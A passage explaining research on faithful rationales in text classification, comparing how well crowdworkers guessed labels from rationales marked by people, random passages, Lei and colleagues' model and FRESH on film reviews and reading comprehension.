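A rationale can be faithful even when it agrees poorly with the evidence people would choose. In the test with the punctuation mark, the rationales from the model that always selected the first sentence accurately showed what its predictor used, and a person reading them could have found the fault. Training a selector to agree with people would make its rationales more plausible, but it would not show whether the selector had decided on the label first.

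Jain and colleagues showed crowdworkers only a rationale and had them guess the label, for 100 film reviews and 100 reading-comprehension questions. The table gives the percentage they got right from continuous passages, along with their results for rationales that people had marked.

| Source of the rationale | Film reviews | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99 | 87 |
| Random passage | 84 | 65 |
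| Lei and colleagues | 88 | 57 |
| FRESH | 92 | 69 |

People judged 84 of 100 film reviews correctly from a random passage and 92 from the passages FRESH selected, a modest improvement. On reading comprehension, they answered only four more questions correctly with FRESH's passages than with random ones, and they did worse with the passages selected by the model of Lei and colleagues than with random ones. People also found continuous passages easier to read than scattered words. They rated the continuous passages from the model of Lei and colleagues the most readable of all, above the passages that people had marked on the film reviews.
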